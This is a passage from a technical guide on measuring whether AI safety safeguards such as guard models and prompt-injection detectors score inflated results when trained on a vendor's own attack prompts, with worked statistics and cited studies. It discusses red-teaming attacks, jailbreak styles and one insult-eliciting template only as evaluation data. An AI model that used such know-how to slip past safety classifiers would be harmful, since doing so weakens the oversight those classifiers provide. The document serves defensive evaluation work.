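In the first experiment, the researchers attached the author's code to each item. BERT's accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). They then trained BERT to name the author from the text alone and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of an author's items and rarely attributes other people's items to that author. BERT generally recognised prolific authors better, and the top OpenBookQA author had written 24% of the dataset.

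The third experiment was the comparison described earlier between unseen authors and a random split. The researchers left out either one of the five most prolific authors or a group of five who had each written little. Only the groups in OpenBookQA showed a consistent drop.

The fourth experiment moved a few of a prolific author's items back into training. On CommonsenseQA, this raised BERT's accuracy for all five prolific authors. Before it had seen any of their work, BERT had already done better on three of the five than on the random split. Some of these authors evidently wrote easy questions, which had hidden the benefit of familiarity. A vendor's test could mislead in the same way if a model scored as high on new authors' prompts as on familiar authors' prompts only because the new ones were easier.

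The author effect was weak in MNLI. Author codes raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which was very unlikely to be due to chance, but BERT was poor at identifying authors, and the added items barely improved its accuracy. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and more even spread of authors made the model less sensitive to any one of them. A safeguard trained on hundreds of thousands of prompts by many people may be similarly insensitive to individual authors.

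### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated all four experiments with a current large model, but later studies have tested parts of them. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) examined questions that ten prolific authors wrote about television clips. Holding out one author at a time lowered the score for nine of the ten, and a model that had learned to guess one author's answers could not guess another's.

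Hate speech research is closer to safeguards because the models have to flag harmful text. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in a widely used dataset. They calculated that a program able to recognise only those two users would have an average F1 of 87%. When they put each user's tweets entirely in training or entirely in testing, two published detectors caught only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. The detectors' average F1 fell from 73% to 44% and from 80% to 35%, although the earlier figures are for sorting tweets into three classes and the later ones for two.

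The researchers then capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second dataset. On a third dataset, the retrained detectors caught 64.4% and 87.3% of hateful tweets, up from about 13% for both, but their false positive rates also rose, from 4.1% and 6.5% to 57.6% and 67.5%. The higher detection rates are not strong evidence for using more authors, because much of the improvement came from flagging more tweets, whether hateful or not. This may be partly because the new training set contained a larger share of hateful tweets.

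Other effects have been small. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), a detector of anxiety in social media posts scored about 0.7 points higher when the same people could appear in both the training and test data.

The size of the effect can also depend on the detector. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors that use the internal activity of two newer models, Llama and Mistral, to predict false answers. The dataset had several questions about each of many scientists. Allowing questions about the same scientist in both training and testing raised AUC by 0.9 to 5 points for one method and by 14 to 20 points for another. The questions shared a subject rather than an author, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a developer can't assume the author effect measured on one safeguard will be the same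 for the next.

A safeguard may also contain information about authors without using it. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, trained BERT to detect hate speech and then tried to identify authors from its internal activity. Among 25 Reddit users, they identified the right author 39.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for always guessing the most common author. They were right 40.7% of the time with the original BERT, which had not been trained on hate speech, so the training had neither removed nor added information about authors. On Twitter data, training raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.2%.

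### Templates and generating models as authors

A shared template can link the training and test sets even if different people filled it in. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote attacks by varying X and Y in "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". If a vendor gives one such template to a training writer and a test writer, author codes will not reveal the connection.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) illustrates the risk of overlooking templates shared by training and test prompts. Its classifier detects prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text for a model to read. The classifier scored 100% on a random split, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. It did worse on attack types missing from its training data.

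The analyst should record the person, template and generating model behind each prompt, where they exist, and count a test prompt as overlapping if any of them also produced training prompts. If 60 of the 180 test prompts by new authors use a template from the training data, the overlap rises from 420 of 600 prompts (70%) to 480 (80%).

Different settings of one generating model should count as the same author, because Sun and colleagues could barely tell the outputs from different settings apart. But if one model wrote every prompt, this rule always gives 100%. In that case, defining an author as a model together with its instructions is more informative.

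Different writers can also produce similar prompts because they were given the same instructions. Parmar and colleagues found that phrases from the instructions' example items recurred in the work of many writers, so two sets with no authors in common are not necessarily independent.

### Clustering prompts with unknown authors

If the prompts have no author codes, the analyst can cluster them, or sort them into groups of similar items without using labels. A common method, k-means, represents each prompt as a point and chooses k starting centres. It assigns every prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

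The analyst should pool the training and test prompts and cluster them twice, once by content embeddings and once by masked style features. Content clusters will mostly reflect subjects and scenarios. Style clusters are more likely to reflect authors, but one short prompt gives little evidence of style. If the vendor's files show which prompts were written in the same session, averaging the style features over each session should help.

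K-means always produces k groups, whether or not the data contain any. One way to choose k is the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The analyst averages this over all prompts and looks for the k with the highest average. In the elbow method, the analyst instead plots the total squared distance between prompts and their cluster centres for each k. This total almost always falls as k rises, so the analyst looks for the k after which it falls more slowly.

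The right number of clusters also depends on the purpose. Bennion and colleagues chose six clusters for harms, while *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 500 clusters of attack strategies among 208,095 prompts from a prompt-injection contest. To group prompts by author, the analyst could start with the number of writers the vendor says it used, try values from half to twice that number, and report whether the result holds across that range.

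Clustering also needs a trial on prompts with known authors. Anthropic's dataset is useful for this because it has an anonymous code for each worker and records which of two hiring platforms they used. The platform is the nearest thing to a vendor label. The trial should compare authors who wrote on the same subjects. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) warns that seemingly separate topics can overlap and make a method look better at recognising authors than it is.

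### What clusters of safety benchmarks represent

Bennion and colleagues clustered prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, so their clusters do not represent authors. They used five benchmarks (Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, GretelAI and AILuminate) and calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each. They compressed the embeddings with UMAP before running k-means. The elbow method indicated five clusters, while the silhouette score indicated six. They chose six, partly because Aegis 2.0's list of harms led them to expect more categories.

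GPT-4 then read four prompts from each cluster and named the cluster using the harm categories in Aegis 2.0. Those names can only describe harms, so the study doesn't show whether any cluster also reflects a shared writer or template. The researchers compared the benchmarks by colouring the points on a plot, but didn't calculate how well the clusters matched the benchmarks.

They acknowledge that the clusters may not hold for other safety data, and they used a confidence level of 85% instead of the usual 95%. They chose settings that gave high silhouette scores on the compressed data, so their score of 0.47 reflects how well the clusters separate in the plot more than how well they separate in the original embeddings.

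A two-dimensional plot can suggest groups but can't test for them. Two vendors' prompts can overlap on the plot while being far apart in dimensions the plot doesn't show. UMAP can also exaggerate gaps, and changing its settings can change the picture. The plot also doesn't show how much separation would occur by chance. It is still a good way to find prompts worth reading. Anthropic's researchers used one to explore their attacks and found small groups about animal abuse and subtle misinformation.

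### Comparing clusters with vendor labels

To measure how well clusters match vendors, the analyst cross-tabulates them. In this invented example, each vendor supplied 100 prompts:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Vendor B | 10 | 70 | 20 |

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is based on pairs of prompts. Let S be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a vendor, C the number that share a cluster, V the number that share a vendor, and N the number of all pairs:

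ARI = (S − CV/N) / [(C + V)/2 − CV/N]

CV/N is the value of S expected by chance. The ARI is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random labels. Here S is 5,300, C is 7,100, V is 9,900 and N is 19,900, so the ARI is about 0.36.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a prompt's cluster reduces uncertainty about its vendor:

I = Σ p(c, v) log₂ [p(c, v) / (p(c) p(v))]

The sum runs over every combination of cluster c and vendor v, and p is the share of prompts in each. With two equally common vendors, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a prompt's vendor. Knowing the prompt's cluster in the table removes 0.37 bits of this.

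Mutual information and the ARI can give very different results. Suppose two vendors each have ten authors, every author wrote ten prompts, and the clustering puts each author's prompts in a separate cluster. Each cluster then contains prompts from only one vendor, so the mutual information between clusters and vendors is the full 1 bit. But the ARI between them is only 0.09, because the clustering has split each vendor's prompts into ten groups. Mutual information is therefore better for comparing many small clusters with vendors, and the ARI is better for comparing clusters with known authors.

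Mutual information rises as clusters get smaller, and it would also be 1 bit if every prompt had its own cluster. To correct for this, the analyst should shuffle the vendor labels many times, keeping known templates and sessions together, and subtract the average mutual information of the shuffled data from the original value.

High agreement can still come from subject matter, so the analyst should also compare the clusters with harm categories. The source labels must also all refer to the same kind of thing. *SoK* describes JailbreakDB, a public collection of 445,752 attack prompts in which a source label can refer to a dataset, a collection or an attack method. Agreement with those labels might only show that the clustering grouped prompts by attack method rather than by author or vendor.

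To connect training prompts with test prompts, the analyst picks out the clusters whose training prompts come mainly from Vendor A and counts the test prompts in them. If these clusters contain 65% of A's test prompts but only 20% of a matched set from other sources, A's training and test sets probably share authors, templates or scenarios, and reading the clusters may show which. A cluster with many prompts from both vendors is also worth checking, because the vendors could share a subcontractor.

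### Effective sample size

Grouping by author also affects how precise a score is, even if none of the test authors wrote training prompts. Someone who finds a weakness in a safeguard will probably use it several times, so their prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information as the clustered test set:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

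Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per author, and r is the correlation between the safeguard's results on two prompts by the same author. Clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the expression in brackets. That expression is the sum of 1 for the prompt itself and r for each of the author's other m − 1 prompts.

With 500 prompts, 25 per author and r = 0.1, the effective sample size is 500/3.4, or about 147. If the safeguard detects 90% of the prompts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, instead of 1.3 for 500 independent prompts. The effective sample size would be 500 with r = 0 and 20, one per author, with r = 1.

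More prompts from the same people add little. If the 20 authors wrote 2,000 prompts between them, the effective sample size would rise only from 147 to 183. With 500 prompts from 100 authors, it would be 357.

When authors contribute unequally, using the average number of prompts per author as m makes the test look more precise than it is. The analyst should set m to the sum of the squared contributions divided by n. Suppose one of the 20 authors wrote 215 of the 500 prompts and the others wrote 15 each. Then m is 101 and the effective sample size is 45.

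With an overall detection rate of 90%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that authors' true detection rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. There seems to be no published value for attack prompts by human authors. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* estimates each worker's effectiveness and shows that some were much better than others, but it doesn't report the correlation. A developer could estimate it by running its own safeguard on the paper's attacks, though they date from 2021 and 2022 and may be too easy now.

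Evidence from related tasks suggests that a correlation of 0.1 is plausible. In *Cascading Biases* (2022), question writers who relied heavily on shortcuts were more likely to produce questions that simple models could solve, so difficulty varies by author. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that the author accounted for 22% of the variance in their detector's output on Reddit comments. With 25 authors and about 230 test comments, chance alone would produce about 10%. A rough correction gives a correlation of 0.13, or 0.10 in a larger sample with 50 authors. On Twitter, the author accounted for 61% of the variance, but that sample came from the same dataset in which two users had written most of the hateful tweets. All these figures reflect both who posted hate speech and whose hate speech was hard to detect.

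Machine-generated attacks are correlated too. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed a model generating attacks over successive rounds. In the earlier rounds, an attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack with the same harmful aim from the previous round had succeeded than if it had failed. If success rates were stable between rounds, this equals a correlation of about 0.13. Two attacks chosen at random from the same model would probably be less correlated.

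Kaur recommends that developers publish the correlation and the effective sample size with their results, but warns against treating the effective sample size as an actual count when computing an exact confidence interval. A beta-binomial model accounts for the clustering directly by allowing the detection rate to vary between authors. Kaur also argues that a campaign in which an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, is a single trial. If a vendor's test set includes every attempt from such a campaign, its effective sample size could be far smaller than its number of prompts.

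## Comparing scores on the vendor's tests and on tests from other sources

To see whether a vendor's training prompts have affected a safeguard's score, a developer can run the safeguard on both the vendor's test and one from another source. Suppose it detects 92% of the attacks in the vendor's test and 71% of those in the other. Training on the vendor's prompts could explain the 21-point gap, but so could several factors unrelated to training.

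### Why a raw gap can mislead

A model may score higher on the vendor's tests because the vendor's attacks are easier. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions with their accuracy on reworded versions. A model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the rewordings. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals. This gap was as large as the one for models deliberately trained on the test, because rewording had made the questions harder for every model.

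The sources may also differ in what they count as harmful. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models, which are safeguards that classify text, on 79,331 prompts from four research datasets. One of the models, Qwen Guard, can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". It detected 84% of the harmful prompts when "controversial" was counted as unsafe, but only 47% when that label was counted as safe. This choice could greatly change the score on a test set with many borderline prompts but hardly change the score on one with only blatantly harmful prompts.

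Scores also depend on the mix of harm categories. Averaged over the 14 guards, the detection rate was 78% for prompts about suicide and self-harm and 43% for threats. Matching the sets by category deals with this, but sometimes the whole task differs. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of 0 on JBB-Behaviors, a newer set. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. However, the detector looks for prompt injections, which are hidden instructions, while the harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors, which comes from JailbreakBench, are mostly plain requests. The detector could miss all of them without having memorised anything.

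### Subtracting the gap of a reference safeguard

A reference safeguard, which never trained on the vendor's data, gives an estimate of how large the gap would be without that training. The developer runs both safeguards on both sets:

| | Vendor's test | Other-source set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested safeguard | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
| Reference safeguard | 80% | 69% | 11 points |

The estimate is the difference between the two gaps:

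estimated exposure effect = (92 − 71) − (80 − 69) = 10 points

The reference safeguard also does better on the vendor's attacks, so 11 of the 21 points probably reflect how easy those attacks are. Economists call this method difference in differences.

The subtraction also removes any advantage that raises both of the tested safeguard's scores equally, even if that advantage came from exposure to the vendor's prompts. The 10 points therefore estimate only the part of the exposure effect that did not carry over to the other source, and that part makes the vendor's test misleading.

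The method assumes that the tested safeguard would have had the same 11-point gap as the reference if it had never trained on the vendor's prompts. This assumption could make the estimated exposure effect too low or too high. If the reference had trained on a few of the vendor's prompts and this added 4 points to its score of 80, its gap should have been 7 points, and the exposure effect is really 14. If familiarity with the other source had instead added 4 points to the reference's score on that source's tests, its gap should have been 15 points, and the effect is only 6.

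### Choosing reference safeguards

Several reference safeguards are better than one, because each has its own strengths. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) developed a method that uses many reference models. They ran 20 language models on a benchmark and on a comparable set of questions, added the expected scores of random guessing, and fitted a smooth curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the comparable set. The estimated effect is how far a model's actual benchmark score lies above the curve. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparable set, which predicts 37% on the benchmark, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 percentage points.

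To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the true effect. The estimates were very close to the true values (r² = 0.94). The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, and nobody seems to have run the same check on safeguards.

The method is less reliable when the two sets come from different makers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 39 points higher on the maths benchmark GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, another maths benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format caused the gap. GSM8K let Phi-2 write out its reasoning, which was its strength, while MathQA required it to choose an option immediately. Comparing Phi-2 with the reference models couldn't correct for this strength because most of them lacked it. Similarly, a safeguard that is unusually good at detecting role-play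 could appear to have an exposure effect if the vendor's test contained more role-play than the set from another source.

Clean reference models can be hard to find. When Xiao and Cheng tried to classify 12 models by whether they predated each of 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no clean model. In a larger group of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged the questions. Guard models present a similar problem because some of their training data is not public, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes. A developer may do best with a version of its own safeguard from before it bought the vendor's data, provided that version isn't much weaker.

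*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) came close to using this design with real safeguards. An uncensored Mistral model wrote 380 of the harmful requests in its test. Another Mistral model, prompted to act as a safeguard, detected about 97% of all the harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased the 380 requests, the Mistral safeguard's detection rate fell to 94%. No other system's score changed much, which suggests that the paraphrased requests were not simply harder. Since only about a third of the harmful requests had changed, the 3-point drop implies a fall of roughly 9 points on those requests. The familiarity here came from related models rather than from a vendor's training data, but a vendor that generates its prompts with a model from the safeguard's own family could cause the same problem.

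### The margin of error

With 500 prompts in each set and all the results treated as independent, the standard error of the 10-point estimate is:

√[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.71 × 0.29 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 500] = 0.036

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 17 points. With 25 prompts per author and a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier clustering example, the variance is 3.4 times as large. The interval then runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the data are compatible with no exposure effect.

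Both intervals are rough approximations because they treat the two safeguards' results as unrelated, although both safeguards saw the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired analysis by author takes account of this:

1. Give each prompt a score of +1 if only the tested safeguard detects it, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 if they agree.
2. Average these scores within each set and subtract. In the example, the averages are 12 points on the vendor's test and 2 points on the other set, so the estimate is still 10.
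3. Draw authors at random from each set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Keep each author's prompts together, and calculate the estimate again.
4. Repeat step 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Suppose that on the vendor's test the tested safeguard detects 75 prompts that the reference misses, and the reference detects 15 that the tested safeguard misses. On the other set, these counts are 45 and 35. If the prompts were independent, the interval would be about 5 to 15 points. With 25 prompts per author and a correlation of 0.1 between the paired scores, it would be about 1 to 19. The correlation could easily be higher. If the tested safeguard has learned the templates of three authors, most of its advantage will be on their prompts, and the interval will be wider.

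Resampling authors doesn't account for the choice of reference safeguard. Dekoninck and colleagues resample the reference models as well as the test questions, but this needs a fair number of models. A developer with only two or three reference safeguards should report the estimate for each separately.

The smallest effect the comparison could detect is worth calculating before buying the test. Xiao and Cheng use 2.8 standard errors, the effect size that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. That is about 13 points for the paired example with 20 authors per set, and it would be about 8 points with 100 authors writing five prompts each.

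### Ceiling effects

A safeguard that already detects nearly everything has little room to improve, and this can hide an exposure effect. Suppose a reference safeguard detects 80% of a vendor's easy attacks and 60% of the harder attacks in another set. The tested safeguard never trained on the vendor's prompts but is better in general. It misses half as many attacks in each set, so it detects 90% and 80%. The formula gives (90 − 80) − (80 − 60), or −10 points, although there is no exposure effect. This error would cancel out a real effect of 10 points. If the vendor's attacks were the harder ones, the same general improvement would look like an exposure effect of +10 points.

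*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports on a guard model that had trained on some of its test items. The model detected 99.9% of a set of Russian prompt injections, missing four, and removing the items it had seen changed the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. As the paper cautions, this stability doesn't resolve the concern about contamination. On another test, S-Eval, removing a contaminated category lowered detection from 80.6% to 78.4%. That drop is also hard to interpret, because the category was a whole family of attacks, almost all of which the guard had detected.

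One partial remedy is to compare odds, the number of attacks detected for each one missed. In the main example, the tested safeguard's odds on the vendor's test are 92/8, or 11.5, and the reference's are 80/20, or 4. The tested safeguard's odds are therefore 2.9 times as high on the vendor's test, but 1.1 times as high on the other set. Dividing 2.9 by 1.1 gives about 2.6, where 1 would mean no exposure effect. In the example of the safeguard that halves its misses, the same calculation gives 0.84, which is less misleading than −10 points but still not 1.

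It is better to avoid the ceiling by using harder prompts and a reference safeguard of similar ability. In the main example, the two safeguards score 71% and 69% on the other-source set, so a general difference in ability is unlikely to explain much of the result. If the developer selects harder prompts by keeping those that some safeguard missed, it should use a safeguard outside the comparison, because keeping the prompts that the reference missed would give the reference a score of zero.

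### False positives at a fixed threshold

Many safeguards give each prompt a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate on every set, but it also blocks more harmless prompts. If the tested safeguard blocks 5% of harmless prompts and the reference blocks 1%, their detection rates aren't comparable. The developer should use a separate collection of harmless prompts to set both thresholds at the same false positive rate, such as 1%, and then keep them fixed across test sets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors that fixes one threshold at a low false positive rate and checks whether it still works on datasets left out of training. Choosing the best threshold for each test set would hide failures, because a safeguard in use can't adjust its threshold to the source of each attack.

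Both sources should also supply harmless prompts, preferably in the same style as their attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on harmless requests put into typical attack formats, such as role-play. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The researchers conclude that the specialised detectors respond more to the form of an attack than to its intent.

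The developer can apply the same formula to false positive rates to check whether the tested safeguard mistakes the vendor's style for a sign of harm. Suppose the tested safeguard blocks 9% of the vendor's harmless prompts and 2% of those from other sources, while the reference blocks 3% and 2%. The result is (9 − 2) − (3 − 2), or 6 percentage points. Some of the safeguard's advantage on the vendor's attacks then probably comes from recognising the vendor's style, and it would wrongly block more prompts from users who happen to write in that style.

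### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Richard Young tested ten guard models on public and new prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest fall, from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, as described earlier. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young describes it as the best at generalising. The study doesn't identify the vendors behind any guard's training data, so it can't measure an exposure effect for a vendor, but it shows how much of a raw gap can come from other causes.

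One cause of the difference in scores is the mix of prompts. The scores are accuracies, which count both harmful prompts blocked and harmless prompts allowed. Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set (500 of 1,300) but only 7% of the new set (10 of 145), so a guard that allowed everything would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, despite detecting no attacks in either. These counts assume the stated total of 1,445 prompts, 510 of them harmless, which fits the results. The rows of the table describing the dataset instead add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless.

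With these counts, it is possible to work out approximate detection rates from the published accuracies. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten new harmless prompts:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public to new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
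| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection rate hardly changed. It allowed most prompts, whether harmful or harmless, so its accuracy fell when a smaller share of them were harmless. Qwen3Guard's lower accuracy did reflect worse performance, since its detection rate dropped by more than 50 points.

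Granite's steady detection rate is less impressive than it looks. Granite blocked 49.9% of all harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. Young's software probably couldn't find a verdict in the responses to the remaining 38% or so. Granite wrote a substantive answer to the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses.

The new prompts were also less openly harmful than the public ones. In one of Young's prompts, the sender claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to a database. Another developer might reasonably label that prompt harmless. Across all the guards, the error rate was 96.8% for attacks with a business framing, compared with 9% to 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench. But it was also above 50% for two public collections of jailbreaks, so public prompts were evidently not always easy to classify.

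The other guards are useful but imperfect references. WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B were nearly as accurate as Qwen3Guard on the public prompts, at 87.1% and 84.8%, and their accuracy fell by 45.6 and 37.9 points on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57.2 points, which is about 12 and 19 points more. These differences are a much better guide to what is unusual about Qwen3Guard than its full 57-point fall. But the 12-point difference is about as large as its 95% margin of error if the guards' results are treated as independent. WildGuard and Granite may also have been trained on some of the public prompts, which would make the differences too small. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that choosing attack styles expected to succeed may have biased the new set.

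Harsh and colleagues found another large gap for a smaller model in the Qwen family. It detected all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 55% of 154 prompts from another research dataset, StrongREJECT. The other four leading guards detected 99% to 100% of both, so StrongREJECT clearly wasn't too hard for guards in general. The difference between the gaps is about 45 points. The Qwen model may have been trained on HarmBench or something similar, but the formula would give the same result if the other four had been trained on data resembling StrongREJECT, or if Qwen's developers define harm more narrowly.

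### Tests with private prompts

An ideal test set from another source would be private, so that no developer could have trained on it, and its makers would have supplied nothing to the developers being tested. Published evaluations usually meet only part of this standard. For example, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results on two public tests and on an internal moderation test, which is private but belongs to the company that trained the safeguard.

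The BELLS-O test is more independent. None of its creators sells safeguards. They used it to compare 33 systems from 17 developers. For most harm categories, they wrote 30% of the prompts by hand, generated another 30% and took 40% from existing research datasets, which some systems may have trained on. The researchers also share the test with approved applicants, so it will probably become less useful as an unseen test.

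The AILuminate benchmark keeps its official test confidential. According to *AILuminate* (2025), three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over the harm categories and two types of user. MLCommons then randomly drew a practice set and the official set, each with 12,000 prompts, from the same pool. If a model does better on the practice set, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. But the comparison can't show whether training on a supplier's data raises a model's score on that supplier's prompts, because all three suppliers contributed to both sets.

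Comparing scores by supplier could show whether a supplier's test prompts are independent of a developer's training data. Suppose a developer had bought training data from one of MLCommons's three prompt suppliers. MLCommons could compare the developer's model on that supplier's prompts and on those of the other two, using models from developers with no such contract as references. The prompts already match by harm category and user type, which removes two of the usual confounds. MLCommons has plotted the prompts by supplier, so it evidently has the labels, but it doesn't seem to have published scores by supplier.

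### What an auditor can do without the training data

An outside auditor who cannot see the training data and can only send prompts to the safeguard can still compare it with reference safeguards, provided the auditor knows which vendors supplied each developer. A signed statement from each developer would help, since the result depends on the reference safeguards not having been trained on the vendor's data.

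Rewording the vendor's test and scoring it again is a poor substitute for a test from another source. Xiao and Cheng examined two models that had trained on a benchmark's ordinary training questions, which is roughly the position of a safeguard tested on its own vendor's set. After correction for difficulty, these models did about 1 point worse on the original test questions than on the rewordings. That was the right result for a method meant to detect leaked test questions, but it means rewording can't reveal a benefit from training on other questions from the same source. The method also missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, even though those models did 33 points better on the rewordings than on newly generated questions after correction for difficulty.

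An auditor might also test whether the safeguard was trained on the vendor's prompts. Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined one such method, Min-K% Prob, which scores a text by its least predictable words. The method had seemed to work on Wikipedia articles, with an AUC of about 0.7, but that result came from another comparison of older texts with newer ones. When the researchers compared training articles with other articles from the same collection, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

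They then replaced the training articles with older articles that the model had never trained on. The AUC for identifying these as training data was again 0.7, so the method had been detecting the articles' age. An auditor who compared a vendor's prompts with another firm's would have the same problem, because a difference in style or subject could look like evidence of training.

Maini and colleagues propose testing whether a model trained on a whole dataset, instead of testing single texts. The data's owner supplies some texts that the model may have trained on and some private texts from the same distribution that the model can't have seen. The auditor calculates 52 membership scores for each text and uses part of the data to learn which scores separate the two groups. A statistical test on the remaining texts then checks whether the groups differ. With 1,000 texts from each group, the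 method detected training on all 20 parts of a large public collection. It produced no false positives when comparing two groups of unseen texts.

A vendor could prepare for this test by randomly holding back some of each author's prompts before delivery. The auditor would also need the safeguard's internal probabilities, which most products don't reveal. Maini and colleagues tested language models that had learned to predict text, and the method might not work on a safeguard that had learned only to give a verdict. Even a positive result would show only that the developer had used the vendor's prompts, not that using them had raised the score. A safeguard that had learned the vendor's templates without memorising any prompts would treat the delivered and held-back prompts alike, so the test could miss a large exposure effect.

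## Retraining the safeguard without the vendor's data

A reference safeguard may differ from the tested one in many ways besides the vendor's data, such as its size or its definition of harm. A developer can avoid most of these differences by training its own safeguard twice, once with the vendor's prompts and once with other prompts in their place, and using the second version as the reference. It then runs both versions on the same tests. The closest published experiments use research datasets rather than vendor data.

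### Building the two versions

Suppose a vendor supplied 10,000 of a safeguard's 100,000 training prompts. If the developer deletes them and retrains, the new version has less training data and may see no examples of some kinds of attack. Either change could lower its score, even if someone other than the vendor had written the deleted prompts. *GuardNet* reports that F1 fell by about 0.16 after a licence audit led the developers to drop several training sources. The paper attributes the drop to losing some of the variety of attacks in those sources. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test had only 50 prompts.

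Leaving kinds of attack out of the training data can greatly lower a classifier's score. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* fell from a perfect score to 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types it had not trained on.

The version without the vendor's data therefore needs 10,000 replacement prompts with the same mix of harm categories, languages, lengths and attack methods. They should come from a source that made none of the test sets, or this version would have its own exposure effect. If the vendor also supplied harmless prompts, the developer should replace those too. The developer must also remove anything derived from the vendor's prompts, such as synthetic prompts that a model wrote using them as examples. The rest of the training stays the same, and the developer sets both versions' thresholds to give the same false positive rate.

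The vendor-specific gain is the part of the improvement that appears only on the vendor's own test:

vendor-specific gain = (V₁ − V₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

V is the detection rate on the vendor's test and O is the average detection rate on the other-source sets. The subscript is 1 for the version with the vendor's data and 0 for the version with the replacement data. V₁ − V₀ is the exposure effect, and O₁ − O₀ is the part of it that carried over to other sources. Here is an invented example:

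| | Vendor's test | Other-source set 1 | Other-source set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the vendor's data | 92% | 73% | 80% |
| With replacement data | 83% | 71% | 79% |
| Difference | 9 points | 2 points | 1 point |

The exposure effect is 9 points. The average gain on the other sets is 1.5 points, so the vendor-specific gain is 7.5.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *UniGuard*, using research data. They trained a small safeguard and tested it on three benchmarks that it had not trained on. They then added examples generated from the training portion of one of them, PolicyGuardBench, and trained it again. F1 rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on PolicyGuardBench, but only from 66.4 to 66.5 and from 74.9 to 75.3 on the other two. The formula gives a source-specific gain of about 5.2 points. Because they added data without removing any, the second version had more training data,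 but that alone should have raised all three scores. They report only one score per benchmark for each version, so some of the gain could be chance.

### Repeating the training runs

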